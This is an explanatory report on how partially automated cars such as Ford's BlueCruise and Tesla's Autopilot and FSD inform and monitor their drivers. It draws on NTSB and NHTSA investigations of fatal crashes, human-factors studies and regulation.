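Better instruction could help drivers who do not know that the car may not respond to a stationary vehicle, but it is less likely to help those who know the rules and pick up a phone anyway. The driver killed at Mountain View had complained about his car steering towards the barrier it later hit. In Volvo's test-track experiments, people with half an hour of training hit the obstacle about as often as people who had only read a short manual, even though trainers had told them that the car did not detect objects on the road.

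The NTSB's findings on the two BlueCruise crashes also suggest that the problem goes beyond instruction. The agency cited overreliance in both crashes, and neither statement of probable cause mentions unfamiliarity with the system. Its six new recommendations include better driver monitoring, automatic braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and tighter limits on speed, but not better owner training.

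But a driver who relies too much on the car may know that they should watch the road and still not know which hazards the car will miss. They might see a glance at the navigation screen as a minor breach of the rules, even though the car could not reliably stop for the Honda ahead at that speed.

A driver's later experience with the car may weaken the effect of even an accurate introduction. Drivers in the AAA Foundation's study covered only 31 miles, too few to show whether a cautious introduction still affects people after months without an obvious mistake by the car.

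## What the car tells the driver on the road

A driver may read the manual once and forget it, but the car can keep them informed throughout every trip with symbols, sounds, vibrations and the way it moves. Suppose a partially automated car is approaching a stopped lorry on a motorway at dusk. To supervise it well, the driver needs to know:

- which mode is on, and so whether the car is steering, controlling its speed or both
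- whether the car has detected the lorry
- what the car is about to do, such as brake or change lanes
- how likely it is to get this right
- whether it has reached a limit, for instance because low sun is dazzling its camera

Carmakers can reliably display which mode the car is in because the software sets the mode. Displaying the system's confidence and limits is much harder because the software has to detect errors in its own perception of the road.

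### Which mode is on

Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Pilots had this problem before drivers did. In 1992, an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

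In both the hands-on and hands-free modes of Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and controls its speed, so the driver can't easily tell from how it drives which mode is active. The NTSB calls the icons for the two modes distinct, but both appear on the same instrument panel, and the driver has to look down to see them. The car can also change mode without the driver choosing to. If a driver in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and goes above 80 mph, perhaps to pass a lorry, the system switches to hands-on mode when the driver most needs to watch the traffic.

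Some mistakes about the mode are more dangerous than others. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is in hands-on mode will keep hold of the wheel, which does no harm. A driver who wrongly thinks it is in hands-free mode will let go, and should get a reminder to hold the wheel. The most dangerous mistake is to let go when only the cruise control is on, because nothing then keeps the car in its lane.

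Data from about ten minutes of the trip before the San Antonio crash show that the Ford switched multiple times between manual driving, cruise control alone and BlueCruise. Twice, BlueCruise went from hands-free to hands-on and displayed an instruction to hold the wheel. The messages evidently worked, since the car detected the driver's hand on the wheel within two seconds each time. The recording ended five and a half minutes before the crash. The NTSB did not cite mode confusion as a cause of either BlueCruise crash.

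A mode icon also doesn't show changes in what the car can do within a mode. BlueCruise could be in the same mode at 60 mph and 70 mph, but its cruise control responded to stationary vehicles only up to 65 mph. A driver could therefore read the icon correctly and still be wrong about what the car would brake for. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise stayed on.

### What the car has detected and what it will do

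Many cars show a small picture of the vehicle ahead once their sensors have detected it. Some, including Teslas, draw much of the surrounding traffic. A driver who sees a lorry through the windscreen but not on the display has a reason to brake. But the driver must compare the two views, notice that the lorry is missing from the display and know what its absence means. That meaning confused most of the volunteers in IIHS's Mercedes study.

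Projecting the information onto the driver's view of the road could make the comparison easier. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies, with 32 and 41 participants, who watched drives in which coloured overlays marked what an automated car had recognised. Overlays on the road scene itself improved situation awareness and kept mental effort low. Participants watched a screen at home in the role of someone in a highly automated car, so the studies do not show whether supervising drivers would catch more of the car's mistakes.

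A car can also explain its actions. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested spoken messages with 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, each person heard either what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or neither.

In an experiment with a car that occasionally intervened, drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. They could feel the braking anyway, and the message may have left them searching for the cause. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience, so a carmaker that chose the message customers liked best would not have chosen the safest one. A driver supervising an automated car would hear such messages far more often and might stop listening. Explanations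 to passengers serve a different purpose, since passengers have nothing to supervise.

### How sure the car is

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could drive itself in the conditions. These drivers took control faster when they needed to than drivers without the display, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. They trusted the car less.

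In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) found a different result for trust. All the drivers did secondary tasks in a simulated car, and half saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changed speed or direction. They also seemed to understand better that the system could fail, yet they rated the car as more trustworthy than drivers without the symbol did.

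Trust fell in one experiment and rose in the other, but drivers responded better to problems in both. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of how well a display works. The invented ratings below illustrate this for a car that drives well on an open motorway but cannot detect a stationary vehicle at high speed.

| Display | Trust on the open motorway | Trust when approaching a stationary vehicle | Average |
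|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Reassuring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

A reassuring display raises trust in every situation, including those where the car will fail. A friendly voice or an attractive animation might do this without telling the driver anything about what the car can do. An accurate display raises trust in situations the car can handle and lowers it in those it can't. Researchers who collect only a single trust rating at the end of a drive would record the accurate display's effect as a loss of trust.

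The extra time that Helldin's drivers spent looking away is a more serious problem in a partially automated car. They seem to have relied on the display, checking the road when it indicated low confidence. That works as long as the display registers every problem. If the car fails to detect another vehicle and the display still shows high confidence, a driver who depends on it may be worse off than one who has no display and keeps watching the road.

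### What the car's motion reveals

A supervising driver can feel the car slow down, lean into a bend or drift towards a lane marking without looking at a screen. Smooth, consistent driving makes these movements easier to interpret. If a car always begins to slow gently about 150 metres behind a slower vehicle, its driver can learn to expect this. If it then approaches a stationary car at 70 mph and hasn't slowed by 120 metres, the driver still has nearly four seconds before reaching it. If the car normally brakes at 60 metres, the driver has less than two seconds left by the time they can notice that it hasn't braked. These distances are illustrative, but they suggest that early braking helps drivers to supervise as well as making the ride more comfortable.

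Smooth steering can also hide a problem from the driver. A car's steering may wander as the lane markings fade, which warns the driver that the system is having difficulty following the lane. If engineers filter out the wandering, the car may steer precisely until it loses the lane altogether. Such precise driving had led some people on Volvo's test track to expect the car to handle the obstacle.

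The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on hands-on systems that yield to light steering from the driver. These systems keep less precisely to the middle of the lane, and drivers can feel this, which discourages them from relying on the car too much. But the imprecision does not necessarily indicate which situations are dangerous. A car that wanders slightly in its lane may be no worse at detecting a stopped lorry than one that stays centred.

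### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to warn drivers when its cameras' view is poor. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. At the time of the change, it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to alert the driver.

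NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to a more detailed engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes of this kind from Tesla's replies, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

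The driver cannot always make up for a missing alert. Anyone can see that visibility is poor in thick fog, but a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road well enough to have no reason to suspect that sun glare is impairing a camera. The driver might notice a problem if the vehicle ahead is missing from the screen's picture of the traffic. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for reconstructions of what the screen would have displayed before each crash.

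The letter states that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. A 2024 software update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also asks why Tesla made the change, whether it tested the effect on drivers, and whether drivers can swipe such alerts away.

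Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected the outcome in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked which cars use it and what tests support the claim.

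Drivers have heard more confident messages outside the car. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify public statements including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who has read this may not take a yellow alert in light fog very seriously.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show how often FSD fails to warn drivers. The number may be higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, which would help relate the crashes to the distance driven. It would also help to know how often people crash in the same glare when driving by hand.

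According to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026), an engineering analysis is typically the last stage before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA was looking into six more incidents when it opened this analysis. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, and NHTSA had apparently announced no outcome by early December 2026.

### Why the car does not warn more often

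Software that alerts drivers at the slightest glare could warn them of nearly every dangerous loss of visibility, but it would also give many false alerts, because most glare is harmless. Suppose that in 100,000 miles a car meets 2,000 patches of glare or fog that would cause no problem and ten that would make it fail to detect another vehicle. The table compares a sensitive setting, which gives a false alert for 5% of the harmless patches, with a strict one, which does so for 0.5%. All the numbers are invented.

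| Setting | Dangerous patches caught | Dangerous patches missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

With the sensitive setting, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 13 alerts, one of them genuine. After a few months of false alarms, the driver might well ignore the genuine one. With the strict setting, the driver would get about two alerts a year and might take them more seriously, but the car would miss half of the dangerous patches. Better sensors or software can reduce both false alarms and missed patches, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

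NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual figures, including how often its software has correctly and wrongly detected poor visibility. It also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in such conditions, and whether those changes made the software miss more real problems. When a car slows in fog, the driver gets a clue that something is wrong, so removing these slowdowns could make the ride smoother but leave the driver less informed.

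A false chime does less harm than false braking, so engineers can set a lower threshold for the warning. In the two Fords that the NTSB examined, the collision warning could respond to a moving object that only the radar had detected, but automatic emergency braking required both the radar and the camera to detect the object.

Correct warnings can also be annoying. Politis and colleagues found in 2013 that warnings seemed more urgent to people, but also more annoying, when they engaged more of the senses, for example by combining a light, a sound and a vibration. The effect on annoyance was smaller than the effect on urgency, which favours using several senses for real emergencies but not for routine messages.

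### Glances at the screen and touch cues

Drivers have to look away from the road to read a visual message about it. The Ford driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Each glance was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for tasks on a car's built-in devices. But the glances added up to four seconds, in which the car travelled more than 130 metres. Between them, he never looked at the road for longer than 0.4 seconds.

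The screen was giving him navigation directions, not information about the automation, but a detailed display of detected traffic in the same place could attract similar glances. A display near the driver's line of sight would shorten those glances, but it could still hold the driver's attention while their eyes pointed roughly at the road.

Vibrations can inform drivers without requiring them to look at anything. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) tested them on people playing Fruit Ninja in a driving simulator while a Level 4 system drove. Different vibration patterns stood for different road and traffic situations. People who received the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often than people who did not. They played the game about as well and did not find the vibrations disruptive.

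Looking up less often is a benefit in a Level 4 car, where nobody needs to watch the road, but it could be dangerous for a driver who has to supervise the car, because the vibrations can only signal what the car has detected. If the car missed a stopped vehicle, a driver who felt no vibration might assume the road was clear. Touch cues would suit partial automation better if they prompted the driver to look at the road, or replaced messages that draw the driver's eyes to a screen.

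Pandey also describes an earlier experiment in which the accelerator pedal gave drivers continuous feedback about the gap to the car in front. In the more critical situations, drivers with this feedback finished tasks such as choosing a CD track faster than drivers without it, while keeping the same gap. This design would be hard to use in a partially automated car because the driver's foot is usually off the pedal.

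### Displays that adapt to the driver

A nervous new owner may need to see that the car has detected the lorry ahead, while a driver who has stopped checking may need a reminder that the car sometimes fails to detect vehicles. A driver at a busy junction may be too occupied to take in either message. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) describes a system that estimates the driver's trust and workload and adjusts how much information it displays. The system was designed for hands-off driving through a city with many junctions.

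The system cannot measure trust directly, so it works with probabilities. It updates them according to whether the driver leaves the automation on and where the driver looks. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the driver's trust is high. At a junction, a high-trust driver would leave the automation on 90% of the time and a low-trust driver 40% of the time. If this driver leaves it on, the probability of high trust becomes

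$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

If the driver also watches the road closely throughout, as 30% of high-trust drivers and 80% of low-trust drivers would, the same calculation lowers the probability of high trust to about 0.46. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why the system needs to track the driver's eyes. A driver who leaves the automation on but watches every move it makes is supervising it properly and may not need any more information.

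The system then chooses the display predicted to bring the driver's trust closest to the level that the car's reliability justifies at that junction, without overloading the driver. Akash, Jain and Misu showed that their model could vary the display in this way. To be useful on the road, it would also need a good estimate of how reliable the car is in each situation. If the car does not detect that glare has impaired its cameras, the system could treat a rightly cautious driver as too distrustful and choose a display meant to reassure them.

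It would also have to suit the individual. Jeevanandam and Jain point out that probabilistic models such as this one need a lot of data. They designed a simpler model to be fitted with about eight minutes of one person's driving, and suggest that a car could keep adjusting it during use. But even in a simulator, their model fitted some participants much better than others. A display based on a wrong estimate of trust could push the driver's trust in the wrong direction.

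## How driver monitoring works and where it fails

Many partially automated cars also have a driver monitoring system, because information about the road is little use to a driver who has stopped supervising. The system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and gives a warning if not. It can usually detect a driver who looks down for several seconds, but it is less reliable at detecting one who keeps glancing up or who faces the road without taking it in.

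### What the sensors measure

Many systems measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, and treat small steering movements as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel and supervising. These systems may not detect a light grip. Some carmakers instead use capacitive sensors, which detect the touch of a hand without any turning force.

Other systems use a camera facing the driver. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a gaze zone. In the two Ford Mach-Es whose crashes the NTSB investigated, the zones included the windscreen, the instrument panel, the centre screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only the windscreen counted as attentive, so the software classed a driver checking a side window before changing lanes as inattentive.

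All these sensors measure behaviour, and the software infers attention from it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A driver whose mind is wandering may still hold the wheel and look through the windscreen. Most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so even a perfect eye tracker would have classed them as attentive.

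### Timers and escalating alerts

A single look away from the road is normal, so the software needs a rule for when to object. The Fords used a timer. Once the driver had looked away continuously for 5 seconds, the alerts began:

1. The instrument panel displayed a warning, with a chime unless the driver was already looking at that panel.
2. If the first warning was silent and the driver did not look up, a chime followed 3 seconds later.
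3. If the driver still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration.
4. Finally the car braked, either to about 6 mph or, if it could not detect the lane lines, to a complete stop.

Carmakers start with mild warnings to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. They add sounds and vibrations because a driver looking at a phone will not see a message on the dashboard. Slowing the car makes any collision less severe and is hard for the driver to ignore. But a car moving slowly on a motorway may be hit from behind, so some cars also make an emergency call.

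As a last step, some systems lock the driver out of the automation for a set time or for the rest of the trip. Lockouts are meant for people who ignore alerts on purpose, but they also require a driver who was just not paying attention to drive by hand.

In the Fords, a single look at the windscreen of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer to zero.

### San Antonio: the last five seconds

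In February 2024, the first Ford hit a Honda standing in the centre lane of a straight, lit stretch of motorway. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped there. Laboratory tests indicated that a brake light or parking light was on at impact, and the hazard lights may have been flashing too. The line of sight was about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, although a car that swerved around the Honda may have hidden it for some of that time. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

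He had received two alerts with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least 5 seconds. After that the system was silent. The monitoring module saved his gaze for the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driver looked at | Length of glance | Ford's timer at end of glance | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
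| 3.6–3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2–1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6–1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2–0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2–0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

Each look at the road reset the timer, so it never came close to 5 seconds. (The first glance may have begun before the recording did.) The software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

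A 0.4-second glance can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly for someone who expects one. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, people who looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took about 2 seconds to respond to a hazard when they looked up. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they responded in about 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

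The NTSB named two contributing factors besides the driver's distraction and overreliance: the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. It also concluded that a timer that resets after such brief glances does not effectively limit distraction.

### Would a stricter timer have prevented the crash?

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, tests monitoring systems against tighter limits. The NTSB compares them with the system in the Fords:

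| | Ford's system | Euro NCAP's test |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not counted | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road each lasted less than 2 seconds, so under Euro NCAP's rule all 4 seconds he spent looking at the screen would have counted towards the total. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which includes those 4 seconds and the two longer glances that had set off the chimes, each lasting at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds.

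This sum slightly overstates what the data show for the last 30 seconds. The first chime came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the glance that triggered it fell outside that period. Excluding that part gives about 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure could be higher, because he may have been slow to respond to the chimes or looked away at other times.

Even so, the 10-second rule might not have produced a warning. The detailed recording starts 3 seconds after the second chime, so he could have looked at the road for 2 seconds in that gap. That would have restarted the count, and the 4 seconds recorded afterward would have been well short of the limit.

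The 3-second rule would more clearly have changed the timing. The last chime would have come 2 seconds earlier if the driver had looked away for 5 seconds, or 5 seconds earlier if he had looked away for 8, so he would have heard it 10 to 13 seconds before the crash.

But he did hear a chime 8 seconds before the crash, about 270 metres from the Honda, and he was soon looking at the screen again. An earlier chime might have had the same result, or he might have looked up at a better moment. Several warnings earlier in the trip might also have led him to put off reading the directions. The comparison shows that Ford's system allowed a pattern of glances that a stricter one is designed to catch, but it cannot show that the driver would have braked under the stricter system.

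Ford has updated BlueCruise since the crashes. According to Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in March 2026 that both crashes would still have happened with the updated version.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, no response

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius was broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car travelling ahead of a Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then hit the Elantra at about 72 mph, killing the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

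The Ford's driver had received an alert 26 seconds earlier for looking away. For the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windscreen, but she neither braked nor steered. An image from the system's camera showed her holding what looked like a phone.

A gaze tracker of this kind estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, but not necessarily what the driver is looking at. The NTSB tested a similar car and found that its system did not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the driver's line of sight. The agency concluded that this limitation would have allowed her to use a phone without getting an alert.

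The driver was probably using her phone, but this is not proven. Her phone records showed no call or text message at the time, and investigators did not have the phone itself. They estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard for presuming impairment, and a test also detected cannabis. Someone that impaired might look straight at a stopped car and not respond.

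Her speed left little time to recover. At that speed, the Elantra was in clear view for about 5 seconds, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the 45 mph limit. The car's sensors first detected a stationary vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact.

Besides the driver's impairment, distraction, overreliance and misuse, the NTSB listed two contributing factors: her speed, and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without its speed-limiting function.

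### What the NTSB asked for

The investigation led to six new recommendations:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including how its safety systems should work together and how fast it should go |
| NHTSA | Require new cars with partial automation to notify the maker of serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record how the automation was working and what alerts it gave |
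| NHTSA | Require monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from objects in front of the driver, and gives alerts soon enough to limit time spent looking away |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars |
| Ford | Keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise and restrict speeding |

The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to have technology that can detect a driver impaired by alcohol and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA missed the deadline Congress had set for a rule on impaired driving technology.

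In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days. Ford had already said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", and noted that one of the two Ford drivers was impaired by alcohol.

The NTSB said that monitoring both gaze and steering torque, as Ford's BlueCruise does, was an improvement on monitoring torque alone. It also noted that Consumer Reports and IIHS had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

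### How new Autopilot users learned the reminders

To study how people adapt to monitoring, Mueller and colleagues lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The cars had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring and relied on steering torque instead.

The first reminder was silent. The centre screen displayed a small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message to apply slight turning force and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car played a tone, then two tones, then a continuous one. The car then slowed down and locked the driver out of the steering automation for the rest of the trip. The system sometimes skipped stages.

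Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage. The rates below are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between drivers.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
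| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became 26% more common between the first week and the last, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers seem to have learned how long they had before the warnings became unpleasant. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

The change was probably larger than 26%. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings, so most were false alarms under the system's own rule. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. By a rough estimate that applies these percentages to the first-stage rates, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

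The researchers also compared the drivers' behaviour during the warnings and in the 10 seconds before and after them. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the centre screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

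These figures describe only the moments around warnings, not whole trips. As false alarms became a smaller share of the warnings, the share of these moments in which drivers had their hands off the wheel would have risen even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The rising number of hands-off reminders per mile is better evidence of a real change. But the study had only 14 people, all new to both the car and Autopilot, and it did not measure whether they became more likely to crash.

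The lockouts are harder to interpret. Four drivers had 16 between them, and one of the four had 12. Mueller and colleagues see the decline from nine lockouts to one as a sign that lockouts deter misuse, but the decline depends heavily on that one driver. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, and two of them did so within seconds at least once. They may have missed the message or not understood it.

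### Attention or compliance?

Drivers learn to do whatever makes a reminder stop. In the Autopilot study, they usually nudged the steering wheel, which requires very little knowledge of the traffic. IIHS president David Harkey said that if people learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do that.

The reminders did change behaviour, perhaps partly for the better. Several short lapses could be safer than one long one, because the driver has more chances to notice a problem. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. San Antonio is an extreme example of such frequent lapses.

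The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Before a first-stage reminder, they spent 77% of the time looking at the road, mirrors and windows. During the reminder, that share fell to 56%, while the share spent looking at the centre screen rose from 12% to 32%. Their gaze mostly returned to the road once the reminder ended. Autopilot's icon was on the same screen as the music and navigation, so a reminder elsewhere might distract drivers less.

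Gaze monitoring requires something closer to supervision, since a driver has to look at the road to see a hazard there. But it can still train drivers to look up just long enough to reset a timer. Requiring a longer look would give them more time to understand the traffic, but would not make them think about it.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to a driver's history. Someone who has had five reminders in ten minutes might get the next one sooner and reach the lockout faster. This would give drivers less reason to learn the timing of the reminders, but the researchers had not tested it. A good test would measure whether drivers notice hazards that the car misses, as well as how quickly they respond to the reminders.

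### False alarms, drowsiness and privacy

Even lockouts in the Autopilot study could begin with a false alarm. In eight of the nine lockout sequences with clear enough video to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel at the first warning. A driver who then let the tones continue was probably not very attentive, but may have thought they were already obeying the first warning.

Cameras avoid this error but introduce others. Stricter limits on looking away may produce more warnings for drivers checking a mirror or a side window. The driver's eyes can also be hard to see. In the Autopilot study, analysts could not code gaze for about a third of the first-stage reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. They worked from ordinary video, and a purpose-built eye tracker may do better.

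Detecting drowsiness requires different measurements from detecting distraction, because a tired driver may still be looking at the road. The monitoring system in the Fords could detect only distraction. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from variability in the driver's steering, but BlueCruise does the steering when it is on, so the driver had no working drowsiness warning. A distraction timer might eventually respond to someone whose eyes have closed, like the apparently sleeping Tesla drivers in the videos, but too late for the warning to be useful.

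A camera image may not show whether a driver is sleepy, as the San Antonio case illustrates. The picture saved two seconds before impact showed one of the driver's eyes apparently closed and the other partly open. He could have been sleepy or just blinking. The record of his glances is better evidence, and it points to distraction.

Better monitoring also means collecting more data about the driver. The Fords stored gaze data and a picture of the driver when a crash or sudden braking triggered a recording. Some also sent Ford information about alerts and whether the driver was looking at the road. Owners had to agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, but they could later withdraw consent and keep the feature. Ford removes identifying details before using the data to test its systems, but it can link some of the data to an individual car for an investigation.

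The NTSB used these records to reconstruct the San Antonio driver's last glances, which his own account would not have revealed, since he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The NTSB wants cars to record more data about alerts, faults and the state of the automation, but its list does not mention pictures of the driver. Investigators could learn a good deal from the data on that list without a video of everyone who uses the system.

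### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 and later examined both the crashes and how the system kept drivers engaged. The agency found that weak driver engagement controls had left a "critical safety gap", according to The Washington Times (2024). NBC DFW reports that the agency linked safety problems with Autopilot to at least 467 collisions and 14 deaths from January 2018 onwards. These counts do not give a crash rate or show how many of the crashes better monitoring would have prevented.

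In December 2023, after a series of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot, more than two million cars in the United States. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere.

The update was meant to make alerts more prominent and add checks when drivers used the steering automation away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. According to the recall text that Teslarati quotes, it would also eventually suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". Unlike the lockouts in the 2020 cars, a suspension can outlast the trip, so drivers have more reason to avoid repeated warnings. But the system still has to infer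 responsibility from what the driver does.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another to assess whether the remedy worked. By early May, it knew of at least 20 crashes since the recall in which Autopilot was thought to be in use. Some crashes would be expected even with an excellent remedy, so to judge this one NHTSA would also need to know how far the cars had travelled and, preferably, how drivers' attention had changed. It had apparently announced no result by early December 2026.

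### Requirements in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze and warn distracted drivers, whether they are driving by hand or supervising partial automation. Euro NCAP's separate limits are voluntary, but a carmaker that wants a top safety rating has to meet them with a system that tracks the driver's eyes.

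IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in the United States in 2024. Its tests cover how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a driver holding an object such as a phone, and how well it prevents drivers from evading the hands-on requirement. Consumer Reports had started its own ratings the year before. The NTSB notes that the two organisations disagree about some cars, so a buyer may get different advice depending on which rating they read.

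The United States still appears to have no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest, but that the agency could write a standard by itself. NHTSA presented some early research results that November. The NTSB now recommends that NHTSA require effective monitoring without waiting for a joint standard.

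NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) states that the agency knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with the system, including the two fatal ones. According to Shepardson, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending in March 2026.

A car that could reliably stop for a stationary vehicle would depend less on driver monitoring. NHTSA has adopted a tougher standard for automatic emergency braking, and the NTSB says the standard's tests address the conditions in San Antonio and Philadelphia. But *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for meeting it from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected.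 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. If it goes ahead, carmakers will have two more years to sell cars that may not brake for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed in the dark.

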